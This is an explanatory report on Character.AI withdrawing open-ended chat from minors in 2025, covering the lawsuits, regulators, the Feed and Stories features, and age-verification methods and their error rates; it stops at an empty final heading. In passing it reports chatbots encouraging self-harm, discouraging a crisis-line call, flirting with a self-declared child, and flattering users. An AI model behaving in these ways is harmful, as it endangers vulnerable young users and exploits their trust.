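# Character.AI's Feed and Stories after the end of open-ended chat for minors

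## Why Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI is an app and website where people chat with AI characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk. The replies are written by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company, Character Technologies, in 2021. In the autumn of 2025, it withdrew open-ended chat, the app's main feature, from everyone under 18 and steered them toward two newer features, the Feed (AI-generated social content) and Stories (interactive fiction).

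Users make most of the personalities on Character.AI, which the company calls Characters. In open-ended chat, a user can write anything and the Character answers in role, with no fixed plot or required end. In the United States, Character.AI admitted users aged 13 and older. Even before the ban, it gave minors a narrower version of chat that used a different AI model and limited which Characters they could reach and what kinds of conversation they could have, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025).

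Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in October 2025. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive that June, said that under 10 percent of them were minors, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That figure counts only users who stated an age below 18. Anand told The Verge, in an interview that also appears in *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, that the company could not learn the "real numbers" until it started using a new age-detection model.

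Account records show a similar share of declared minors. Kentucky's attorney general counted more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, of which over 2.1 million, or a little under 10 percent, had a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an October 2026 court notice in which a coalition of state attorneys general repeated those figures. The states also thought the company had probably filed a good deal of minors' data as adult data. Two million is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the monthly users the company knew were minors, but the true number of minors was probably higher. TIME reported more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform.

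### Lawsuits, safeguards and regulators

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year, aged 14, after months of long and intimate conversations with Characters. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) recounts Garcia's argument that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them in 2024 and licensed the company's technology.

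Two Texas families also sued that December, on behalf of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old. They alleged that a chatbot had told one of the two to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The families wanted the service taken offline. Parents in Colorado and New York also sued after Garcia, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

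These claims remain allegations, because the parties agreed to settle before any court had decided whether conversations with a Character caused a death or an injury. ABC 17 News reported that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed Garcia's agreement with the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements as "in principle", and the terms stayed confidential.

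Outsiders could test some of the critics' claims about the platform without relying on the lawsuits. Dupré writes that shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism reporters found many Characters devoted to suicide, one of which dissuaded a reporter from contacting a real crisis line. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism tried a Character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting after the reporter, an adult, said she was a child. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with specialists from a Stanford mental-health laboratory on its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised against any use by people under 18. These tests are good evidence that harmful material got past the company's filters, but much weaker evidence of how often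 ordinary teenage users encountered it or how it affected them.

The company first responded with narrower measures. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company released a set of safety features in December 2024, days after the Texas families sued. A link to a suicide-prevention line now appeared when a conversation touched on self-harm, and all users got a reminder after an hour of chat. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also described planned controls that would let parents see how long their children spent on the service and which Characters they talked to most. Anand later said that the company had lost much of its under-18 audience because of the restrictions. He said those teenagers had moved to other platforms "which are not as safe", but gave no figures.

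Government pressure built more slowly. Several states opened investigations after Garcia's suit, and 44 attorneys general signed an open letter warning chatbot companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, as 404 Media reported. By autumn 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affect children. The inquiry involved no accusation of wrongdoing. In October California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, and on 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban them for minors nationwide. No state sued Character.AI until Kentucky did in January 2026.

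### The announcement of 29 October 2025

The company announced the next day that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. A limit of two hours a day took effect immediately, according to Newsday, and the company planned to lower it to zero over the following weeks. Minors kept their accounts and could still read their old conversations, although SiliconANGLE (2025) described the measure as barring them from the app. "We're not shutting down the app for under 18s," Anand told TechCrunch, in an interview that BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reprints in full. The company would continue to offer minors ways to make videos, stories and "streams", in which two Characters interact. It also promised new age checks to enforce the rule.

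Along with the ban, Character.AI promised to found and fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent nonprofit that would work on safety in AI entertainment (MLex, *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat*, 2025). Anand argued that the industry was doing plenty of work on coding but too little on AI that powers entertainment. It is unclear whether the lab ever opened. The similarly named c.ai labs, which went live on 4 February 2026, is instead a testing ground for new products, according to Ding's *Character.AI Launches c.ai Labs for AI Entertainment Experiments* (2026). The company's bankruptcy notice of October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai*, does not mention a safety lab.

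In its post of 29 October, the company attributed the decision to recent news reports and questions from regulators. The regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly". The company said it had also weighed feedback from safety experts and parents. In a separate statement, it apologised to its younger users, told them that most of them used the service creatively and within its rules, and called the removal "the right thing to do". Futurism pointed out that the company did not mention the lawsuits in the announcement and cited no safety research of its own.

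### How far the stated reasons explain the ban

In interviews around the announcement, Anand most often explained the decision by saying that nobody yet knew what long conversations with a chatbot do to teenagers. "We don't know whether they're good or bad," he told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star. According to CCStartup, he told Mashable that the company was not responding to specific safety concerns and pointed to OpenAI's recent acknowledgement that lengthy conversations can become unpredictable. He was slightly more definite with TIME, citing research from OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, and saying that the long-term effect of chatbot use "could be unhealthy, or is not fully understood".

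This reason explains the decision to end open-ended chat better than critics tended to acknowledge. Removing it entirely makes sense if long, unstructured conversations may themselves be the problem. If the company had been worried only about sexual or violent content, the obvious response would have been more filtering, which it had already been doing for most of a year.

But the company published nothing from its own records, although its millions of daily users put it in an unusually good position to study the question. It also left the product unchanged for adults. Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project and a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the design features that foster emotional dependence in adults as well as children. The company's stated concern may still have been sincere, since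 a company can reasonably be more cautious with minors than with adults, but that concern alone did not determine which users the ban covered.

Character.AI partly conceded that legal and regulatory exposure contributed to the ban. It cited regulators' questions in its own post, but Anand told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and stressed that Garcia's case originated before he became chief executive. The case did predate him, but it was still pending against the company when he made the decision.

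Still, the sequence of events gives his denial some support. Garcia sued a year before the ban, and during that year the company responded to the families' suits by adding filters, reminders and parental tools. The changes in the autumn of 2025 were mostly on the government side: the federal inquiry, the California law and then the Senate bill, announced one day before the ban. Regulation therefore explains the date better than litigation does. But the suits probably played some part, because ending chat would limit new claims of the same kind, even though it could not undo liability for past conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that a year later the company told a bankruptcy court that potential litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement" had contributed to its shortage of cash.

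Anand also argued that the company was already moving away from companionship. He told TechCrunch that a chatbot acting as a friend or conversation partner did not fit the company's vision, and he told Bloomberg that the company would eventually have taken chat away from minors in any case. The shift toward entertainment did begin before the ban. Dominic Perella, the acting chief executive before Anand, had already described Character.AI as an entertainment company rather than a companion service. In a July 2025 CNN interview carried by Egypt Independent, Anand talked about people co-creating stories for fun instead of consuming "brain rot" on social media. By late October, he said, the company had spent almost seven months building new formats, and several of them were already live.

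This history explains why the company had something else to offer teenagers, but not why it ended their access to chat. Before November 2025, the company had added every new format alongside chat without replacing anything, and adults kept both. The plan reduced what the company stood to lose from the ban, since minors were a small and shrinking part of the declared audience and some of them might stay for the new features. Anand called those features "the big bet we're making to bring back under 18s if they do churn", meaning if they left.

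He also told TIME that he was "pretty sure" typed conversation would return for minors once the company had better safeguards. This suggests that Character.AI suspended a popular feature because it could not yet show regulators, or itself, that the feature was safe, and not because it had outgrown chat as a product for teenagers.

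## How the Feed and Stories work

Character.AI built the Feed for all its users, months before it ended open-ended chat for minors. Mehta (2025) reports in *Character.AI is adding a social feed to its app* that the Feed came to the company's website in June 2025 and to the mobile apps on 4 August. Stories followed on 25 November, the deadline for ending minors' access to open-ended chat. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* described it as the company's first format designed specifically for teenagers. A report carried by TechYes noted that Stories was open to everyone, although the company pitched it as an improvement for users under 18.

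Stories was meant to be used "in lieu of open-ended chat", according to a company post quoted in Aggregoctt's *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*. But the Feed was partly for showing off conversations and finding new Characters to talk to, so it lost some of its purpose for users who could no longer chat.

### What people post on the Feed

The Feed looks much like other social media. Users scroll through posts, like and comment on them, and follow the people who made them, but AI generates most of the content. ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’* lists five kinds of post from the company's launch announcement. They include excerpts from a user's conversation with a Character, cards that preview a Character and invite the viewer to talk to it, and images that the app generates from a user's chats.

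The other two involve less conversation. To make a Stream, a user picks Characters and a topic, then watches without taking part as the app generates a debate, a video diary or a "roast battle", in which the Characters trade comic insults. AvatarFX, the company's video generator, turns a still image and a short script from the user into a video within seconds. The image does not have to show a Character, so the tool depends on filters to stop someone from animating, for example, a photograph of a classmate.

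PYMNTS's *Character.AI Launches Interactive User Social Feed* adds Scenes to the list. These are ready-made storylines that a user can enter with a Character. A Welsh government guide for families describes them as short stories or dialogues that Characters act out and other users can then play.

Users can also make new posts from most of these. Neowin's *Character.AI's mobile app is getting a social feed* reports that a viewer can change a post's story, take over its leading role, set an AI debating, or trade comic insults with one. ETCentric, drawing on a review in Tom's Guide, adds that users can direct a Character to join the conversation under a post or continue its dialogue. Anand told Forbes that this meant "doomscrolling is dead", because people would create things together instead of scrolling passively. The company hoped for this, but users can still scroll without creating anything.

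### How Character.AI moderated the Feed

Character.AI screened the Feed with classifiers (programs that sort content automatically) and a trust and safety team. Users could flag a post for review or hide it from their own view.

There was reason to doubt from the start that this would be enough. Futurism's reporters had found Characters devoted to suicide in 2024, so the company's filters were already known to miss harmful material. Such failures could do more harm on the Feed, because a post can reach many people and others can build on it, while a bad reply in a private chat reaches one person. The platform also had more than 100 million Characters and over three million active creators, according to Forbes figures reported by ETCentric. Anand said that many of those creators updated their Characters hundreds of times a month, so a Character that was harmless when a moderator checked it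 might not stay that way.

The company's Safety Center, a set of web pages for users and parents, does little to settle these doubts. ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure* found that the center's overview page links to community guidelines but does not give moderation criteria, describe automated or human review, or state when the company takes action against a user. The criticism is fairly mild, because an overview page can reasonably leave such details to the documents it links to. To judge the Feed, outsiders would need data such as how many posts users flagged, how many the company removed and how long removal took.

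### What minors could still use

From 25 November, minors could not create or talk to Characters, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the cut-off began a day earlier in the United States, with other countries to follow. It lists five features that minors kept: the Feed, Streams, AvatarFX, Stories and Imagine (the app's image generator). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* also reported that minors could still generate images, within safety limits.

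Other accounts mostly agree. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists videos, stories and streams, the three things the company promised in October. Trend Hunter's *Character.AI Stories Replaces Open Chat for Younger Users* appears to be wrong that Stories is the only option left for younger users.

None of these lists mentions Scenes. My best guess would be the obvious one, that minors lost them.

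Playing a Scene means talking to a Character inside a prepared plot. This is open-ended chat with a scripted beginning, so minors could easily have gotten around a ban that still allowed it. However, the absence of Scenes from a list is weak evidence that minors could not play them, and minors may have kept seeing Scenes in the Feed even if they could not play them.

Other Feed posts raise the same problem. A teenager could view a Character's card but could not start a chat from it or produce new chat excerpts. TechRadar's list includes the Feed without separating reading from posting or commenting. Minors could evidently open the Feed and make images, videos and Streams. They could probably comment too, since commenting does not normally involve talking to a Character. But if users could still summon Characters into the comments under a post, a minor could have exchanged messages with one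 there, in public. It is unclear whether Character.AI prevented this.

### Making and playing a Story

A user begins a Story by choosing two or three Characters and a genre, then writes a premise or leaves it to the AI. The app presents an illustrated narrative that stops at intervals so the user can decide what happens next. Moen (2025) writes in *Character.AI Launches 'Stories' for Interactive Adventures* that users can also replay a Story along different routes and share it on the Feed. Other people can then play it, according to the Welsh guide.

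Users can also start from a template. TechRadar's reviewer tried one called *Cafés and Cloaks*, about a vampire princess who hides from the Royal Guards by working in a magical café. Each segment had an illustration, and at fixed points in the plot the reviewer had to pick one of three actions. The reviewer could not talk freely with the princess or any other character.

Character.AI presented this structure as a safe way for teenagers to keep creating on the platform without the risks of freeform chat, according to CCStartup's *Character.AI debuts choose-your-own-adventure Stories for teens amid ongoing scrutiny* (2025).

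### Whether the branches are written in advance

Accounts of Stories differ on how much of the plot exists before the user starts playing. Trend Hunter describes "preset options" that keep every plot within "predetermined limits", which suggests a finished script. According to the report carried by TechYes, Character.AI creates the narrative after the user chooses the Characters, genre and premise.

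The second account must be right for any Story whose premise the user typed, because nobody could have written that plot beforehand. It is harder to tell whether the AI writes all the branches at once or continues the Story after each choice. The most direct evidence comes from test versions. In the version described in TestingCatalog's *Character AI tests new Stories feature ahead of official release*, the app generated new chapters in real time as the tester swiped, and the tester never reached an end. A later version, described in TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection*, generated two continuations for the user to choose between and had alternate endings.

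The company may have changed the method before release, but the number of possible segments is another reason to think they are generated during play. Suppose a Story offers three choices at each of five points, and its branches never rejoin. It would have 3⁵ = 243 endings and 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 segments, each with its own illustration. A user would see six segments in one playthrough. Producing the other 358 in advance, for a premise that perhaps one person will ever play, would waste a lot of computing power.

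The company could avoid most of that cost if different branches led back to the same events, and the fixed waypoints in TechRadar's test may have worked this way. It also makes more sense to write templates in advance than custom Stories, since many people play the same template. Most likely, then, the AI writes custom Stories as the user plays, perhaps following a rough outline, while some templates are wholly or partly written in advance. Character.AI says, in Moen's paraphrase, that choices create "new paths and possibilities", which fits either method.

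### The same plot in Stories and in chat

An invented example shows how this differs from open-ended chat. Ana, who is 15, chooses two Characters, a retired detective and a nervous ghost. She picks mystery as the genre and types the premise that someone has stolen the oldest book in the school library. The app shows the pair in the dark library, with a few lines in which the ghost admits hearing footsteps. Ana can search the cellar, question the caretaker or follow the footprints. She chooses the cellar and gets another picture, more text and three more options. After several more choices, the detective finds the book, and Ana can go back and question the caretaker instead.

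In open-ended chat, Ana would have told the detective about the theft in her own words, and could then have typed anything. If she had mentioned that nobody at school had spoken to her that day, the detective would probably have responded with sympathy and a question, and the book might never have come up again. She could have returned to the conversation every night from then on. Characters remember information from recent chats, so the detective might have asked her how school was going.

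In the Story, Ana cannot change the subject to her day, because none of the three options is about it. The detective also has no continuing private relationship with her, and the plot ends. These limits fit well with the company's stated worry about the effects of long conversations. A Character that cannot respond to what a teenager confides has much less opportunity to become her confidant, flatter her, or agree with whatever she says.

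Stories does less to address worries about content. Ana still writes the premise, and she could have asked for a plot in which the detective befriends a lonely girl at her school. The AI would then write about something close to her own life, and that text could go wrong in the same ways as a chat reply. Harmful material should be rarer because she could steer freely only once per Story instead of at every turn, but the company would still need to filter both the premise and the output.

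Ana also has reasons to come back. She may already know the Characters from months of chat, each Story has endings she has not seen, and she can compare the endings she reaches with her friends'. Games and serial fiction have the same attractions, which seem less worrying than a Character that appears to miss her but could still take up a lot of her time.

### Changes in 2026

During 2026, Character.AI kept adding visual formats, but chat remained central to what it offered adults. 404 Media reported that the app was heavily promoting a feature that animated a Character on video, in place of traditional chat, while adding advertisements and tightening limits on free use.

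On 9 July the company launched (c.ai) Series, a set of microdramas (short, cheaply made soap operas filmed vertically for phones). The first three were a summer romance, a paranormal horror story and a survival drama (Yildirim, 2026, *Character.AI’s Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back*). An in-house studio produced them with some help from AI, according to *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession* (Vivek, 2026). The company's longer-term aim was to give users tools to generate their own.

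After each episode, viewers could chat with its characters, question them or act out new plots with them. Only adults could do this. Yildirim mentions no age limit on watching the shows, so the restriction may have covered only the chat.

Series combined a fixed plot with free conversation, which Stories had kept separate. The company advertised that "the Characters do not disappear when the episode ends", and said this created a "deeper connection" with fans. It also hoped to learn from the chats which Characters and plots people wanted more of. Chatbots were now the main selling point of a new entertainment format for adults, though Anand had told The New York Times in October 2025 that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

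By September, users could also put their Characters into comics. *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), a company blog post, explains that Character.AI had adapted an open-source image model, Qwen-Image, to keep a Character recognisable across images. The company wanted images within seconds and at a fraction of the usual cost. Stories has the same needs, since the same two or three Characters appear throughout. But much of the new image-making still started from chat, where the user tapped once and the app wrote the image prompt from the conversation. A minor with no current conversations would have had to start another way.

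On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that all services were still available and that paid subscriptions would continue for the time being.

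## How the company tried to tell minors from adults

Character.AI had to identify minors before it could take open-ended chat away from them, but for most of its history it knew only what users told it about their age. For the ban, it added an age model, a program that estimates from people's behaviour whether they are under 18. It also hired an outside company, Persona, to check the age of anyone who disputed the result. Such methods, from typing in a birth date to showing a passport, are called age assurance.

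### The stated birth date

Everyone who opens an account gives a date of birth. The minimum age is 13, or 16 in Europe and the UK, according to ConductAtlas' *Age Restrictions (13/16 Minimum)*. A user who states an age under 18 gets the minors' version of the app, and the company keeps that age on file. An adult placed in the wrong age bracket can write to customer support.

Until late 2025 the company checked age only by asking users for their birth date, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began the state's lawsuit. A child could reach the adult version by typing an earlier year. A teenager who had given a true date could open a second account with a false one and so avoid the activity reports the company offered to parents.

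### The age model

The age model was meant to identify users who had lied about their age. It analysed the types of Character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER, and the chats, according to Futurism, which cited Anand's comments to The New York Times. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site that followed the company's posts on Reddit, also lists login details, other activity on the platform and information from linked social media accounts.

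*Character ai under 18 chat ban* explains that the company planned to run both new and existing users through the model. If the model classes someone as an adult, nothing changes, and they may never notice the check. If it classes them as a minor, the app immediately moves them to the minors' version.

It is unclear how much weight the model gives each signal. Taste in characters is an unreliable sign of age, since a 30-year-old who mostly talks to characters from a children's cartoon could easily be mistaken for a 13-year-old. Anand wrote on Reddit that the company was working with Google to use the age checks Google already runs on its accounts, partly to flag fewer adults by mistake. It is also unclear whether this ever launched.

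The model has the advantage of needing no new information from users, because the company already holds their chats and activity records. I have found no sign of a limit on how long the company keeps the age estimates.

Having a model also makes it harder for the company to claim it doesn't know which users are minors. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of age limits on other companies' chatbots, accuses online services of frequent "willful ignorance", meaning they can identify children but claim they can't and do nothing. This could matter in Colorado, where privacy law places extra duties on platforms that know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is a minor.

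### Face scans and identity documents

An adult whom the model flags as a minor can appeal through Persona. The user first submits a selfie, from which Persona estimates their age. If the selfie is inconclusive, Persona asks for a government ID. A user who is still placed in the wrong age group can submit a support ticket.

Character.AI said it would never have direct access to the documents and that Persona would delete them after a week. PiunikaWeb does not report a similar time limit for selfies. Most adults would never have to supply a document or a selfie, since the company asks only people it suspects of being minors.

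The appeal is meant for adults wrongly flagged as minors, but minors whom the model has correctly flagged can also use it. A 17-year-old who looks 21 might pass the selfie check and get open-ended chat back.

The appeal did not work smoothly at first. Cubbins (2025) reported on 17 November that adults, including an 18-year-old with a paid subscription, were getting warnings that they would lose chat within a week, while the option to verify their age was missing from their settings. Some of them may not have been flagged, because the company may have sent the warning to many accounts as a general reminder. As a crude test of whether they had been flagged, users chatted for two hours to see if the app cut them off.

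The checks also began only in the United States. On 25 November, the day the ban was due to take effect, PiunikaWeb (2025) cited a company help page saying that users elsewhere would not yet see the age check and did not need to do anything. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand confirmed that they had seen no prompts. The company was probably still relying mainly on stated birth dates outside the United States at that point.

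### What the error rates would mean

Character.AI does not appear to have published error rates for any of these checks. An example with invented rates shows why they matter.

Suppose the service has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors, and the model catches 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would catch 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000. It would also flag 900,000 of the 18 million adults, so a third of the 2.7 million users it flags would be adults. The share is this high because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

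The company could make the model stricter. If the model then caught 95 percent of minors and flagged 10 percent of adults, it would miss only 100,000 minors but flag 1.8 million adults, almost half of everyone flagged.

Suppose everyone the model flagged as a minor in the first case appeals through Persona. If the selfie check clears 80 percent of the adults, the other 180,000 have to show a document. If it also wrongly clears 5 percent of the minors, 90,000 of them get open-ended chat back, in addition to the 200,000 the model missed.

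The overall catch rate could also be high even if the model were poor. If 1.6 million of the 2 million minors gave their real age, the company would need no model to find them, and it could reach 90 percent overall by catching only half of the 400,000 who lied. The catch rate among minors who claimed to be adults would be more useful, but it is the hardest to measure because the company does not know who they are.

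### How the checks performed after the ban

The CBS News programme 60 Minutes reported on 7 December 2025 that its journalists had easily reached the adult version of the platform that week by lying about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental-health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting.

This is good evidence that a false birth date still got people into open-ended chat after the ban. It is weaker evidence about the age model, which relies on users' behaviour and would have had little to analyse from a new account. The journalists were also adults, so the model may have been right not to flag them. A better test would follow real teenagers' accounts for several weeks, with their parents' consent, and count how many the model flagged. I know of no such published test.

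Still, the delay is a weakness. If the model needs a week of chat to recognise a child, the child can use open-ended chat for that week despite the ban, and can then open another account.

Some of the other evidence is too old to show whether the new age checks work. The 60 Minutes report also featured researchers from a parents' group who had logged 50 hours of conversations with Characters. ParentsTogether Action (2025) published that work in September 2025, before the checks existed. The researchers used accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Those results help show how safe chat was for minors the company already knew about, but not whether it could identify other minors. The states' bankruptcy filing quotes a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old, possibly from the same project. No date places that test after the ban, so it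 can't be counted against the new checks either.

A briefing by Australia's regulator, eSafety (2026), said that none of four companion services, including Character.AI, had robust age verification. But eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025, before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Character.AI told the regulator that it had made or planned improvements, including age assurance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies (character.ai) compliance* (2026).

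Kentucky's January 2026 complaint concerns the new checks and alleges that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by using a fake birth date or other widely known workarounds. The state cites the 60 Minutes test but makes part of the claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without first-hand proof.

A larger coalition of states made similar claims in the bankruptcy court on 14 October 2026, arguing that the restriction covers only the minors whom the company correctly identifies and that users can get around it. The first point is true of any age limit. On the second, Bot Mutiny's account of the filing mentions tests by outside groups but none by the states.

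The coalition also wanted any buyer of Character.AI to use age checks that do not rely only on stated birth dates. The company already had such checks, at least in the United States, so the demand was partly to keep them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) stresses that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a future owner could reverse them.

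Evidence of errors in the other direction is mostly anecdotal. In *Character AI Age Verification Error Blocks My Messages*, a Şikayetvar complaint dated 24 March, an iPhone user described being locked out for hours after about an hour of chat. The app told the user to verify their age, but the verification page returned an error. The complaint gives no year, but it must date from 2026 because the verification option did not exist before late 2025. A single complaint is not evidence of how common the fault was, and the user could have been a minor.

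### Why official guides disagree

The Welsh government tells families in a guide on Hwb, its education site, that Character.AI has no age verification and that users can easily enter a fake age. The page was still online in August 2026, but it describes the company as "working to ban" minors from open-ended chat, so the text probably dates from around November 2025. The statement about age verification may well have been correct then, because the company had not yet introduced its age checks in the UK.

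A May 2026 version of Australia's eSafety guide lists both a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and the complete ban on open-ended chat. The limit was a temporary step before the ban, so its mention is most likely left over from an earlier version. Given the iPhone user's complaint, though, the company may still have been using time limits in some countries as it extended the ban. The company's help page is a better source for the rules in November 2025 because it distinguishes between the United States and everywhere else.

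### What the 2.1 million accounts show

The states' filing repeats Kentucky's count of more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18, up to 13 March 2025. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) describes these accounts as "2.1 million minors", but the number of accounts with a declared age under 18 is not quite the same as the number of minors.

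The 2.1 million figure counts accounts, and one teenager may have had several. It includes every account created by that date, including any abandoned ones and some whose owners have since turned 18. These problems make it too high as a count of individual minors using the service. But it also leaves out every child who claimed to be an adult, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

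The figure shows that the company had a great many users who openly said they were minors, months before it built the age model. The count ends more than seven months before the company announced the model, so it cannot be used to judge how well the model worked.

### Privacy and the case for checking

On the day of the announcement, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy while doing so. The company partly answered this within two days by describing Persona's role and the one-week limit on keeping documents. JD Supra's *Social Links* also warned that using identity documents and behavioural signals could lead to discrimination as well as a loss of privacy. For example, an adult without a government document may have no way to appeal if the selfie check fails.

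The argument for age checks is that an age limit does little if a child can pass it by typing a different birth year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* described an "urgent need" for age checks that work at scale, especially as OpenAI was planning erotica for verified adults. According to eSafety, Australian law requires companies to either stop companion chatbots from generating content such as sexually explicit material or use appropriate age assurance, with penalties of up to $49.5 million for defying a direction to comply.

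The first option avoids the privacy problem, because a company doesn't need to know its users' ages if its service is safe for everyone. But it would not have solved Character.AI's problem. The company said it was worried about long conversations themselves, and it wanted to keep selling them to adults, so it had to tell minors from adults.

Asking only suspected minors for a selfie or a document seems better than asking everyone. The larger privacy risk probably lies in the chats, which Persona's promise to delete documents doesn't cover. The company holds chats from both adults and minors, and they became part of the dispute over its sale. The states argued that chats can reveal enough about a person's job, home and location to identify them, even after a company removes names.

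## How the change was received and what became of it

Most of Character.AI's critics welcomed the end of open-ended chat for minors but disagreed about how much it would change. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families then suing the company, gave the warmest response. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), he said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company "take responsibility in this manner". He hoped other chatbot developers would follow, but added that they still had to answer for what they had already done.

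Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project also represented families, was less impressed. She argued that the ban did not change "the incentives to design these products differently", because adults were also susceptible to the manipulation built into chatbots. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern harm to adults. In its *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025), the group objected to people of any age having to use a product designed mainly to "gather and profit off of user data".

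Jain was right that little changed for adults, who kept chat. Her objection is weaker for minors, because the ban ended their access to open-ended chat regardless of the company's incentives. Those incentives would matter again if the company brought back typed conversation for teenagers, which Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, had said he expected it to do.

Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, saw the ban as healthy self-regulation. She compared it to age ratings for films and video games and said the First Amendment encouraged companies to choose their own audiences. But those ratings usually come from an industry-wide body, while Character.AI set this rule itself and could drop it. Megan Garcia, the first parent to sue, said the company's plan for checking ages was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work.

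Stories drew a sharper reaction. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates called it an admission that the company's products had been "inherently unsafe for young users from the beginning", and many saw it as damage control. The company said Stories would not reuse sensitive material from a teenager's old conversations.

The advocates read too much into the new format. A company may restrict a product without being sure the old version was harmful, and Anand had said he wasn't sure. But his uncertainty is a poor defence of the earlier product, because it means the company had let 13-year-olds hold long conversations with chatbots for years without knowing how this affected them.

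Users also complained about changes to the chat models. 404 Media reported that the company had replaced several popular AI models with a set called Pipsqueak 2, which one user described as "lobotomized" and more inclined to narrate action than to take part in dialogue. The outlet also criticised new content filters and "invasive age verification". It does not give the users' ages, but those complaining about the new models were presumably adults, or minors whom the age checks had missed, since minors had already lost chat.

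### The warning about sudden withdrawal

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, published in November 2025, that teenagers who lost a Character too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. She said parents did not realise that their children might feel "like their best friend just died". She asked California's public health department to warn parents. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

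Halpern said that at least some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. KQED reports that the Florida 14-year-old whose death led to the first lawsuit became despondent after his mother took his phone away. She later came to see this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. This is one case, and he had also spent months in the conversations that his mother blamed for his breakdown, so the effect of losing the chatbot can't be separated from the effect of using it. Still, the warning was worth acting on even with limited evidence, because it takes parents little effort to watch a teenager closely for a few weeks.

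The company replied that it was making the change gradually. A spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, limited daily chat time, and given teenagers lists of other forums and mental-health resources. It had also announced the ban in the app, on its blog, and on Reddit and Discord to give users time to adjust.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought this was better than stopping overnight but still too fast. He wanted the company to put distressed teenagers in touch with clinicians and to teach parents how to recognise dependence on a chatbot. He told KQED that "Character.AI built this problem" and was now "pulling the plug" without supporting the people affected.

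The company told Fortune (2025) that the time limits would "ramp down" over the coming weeks, but the change was less gradual than that suggests. The average user, counting all ages, spent well under two hours a day on the platform, so the initial two-hour limit would have affected only unusually heavy users. These were probably the teenagers Halpern was most worried about, and they had less than four weeks to go from two hours to none. If long conversations were harming them, though, a slower phase-out would have prolonged the harm.

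### What happened to the teenagers

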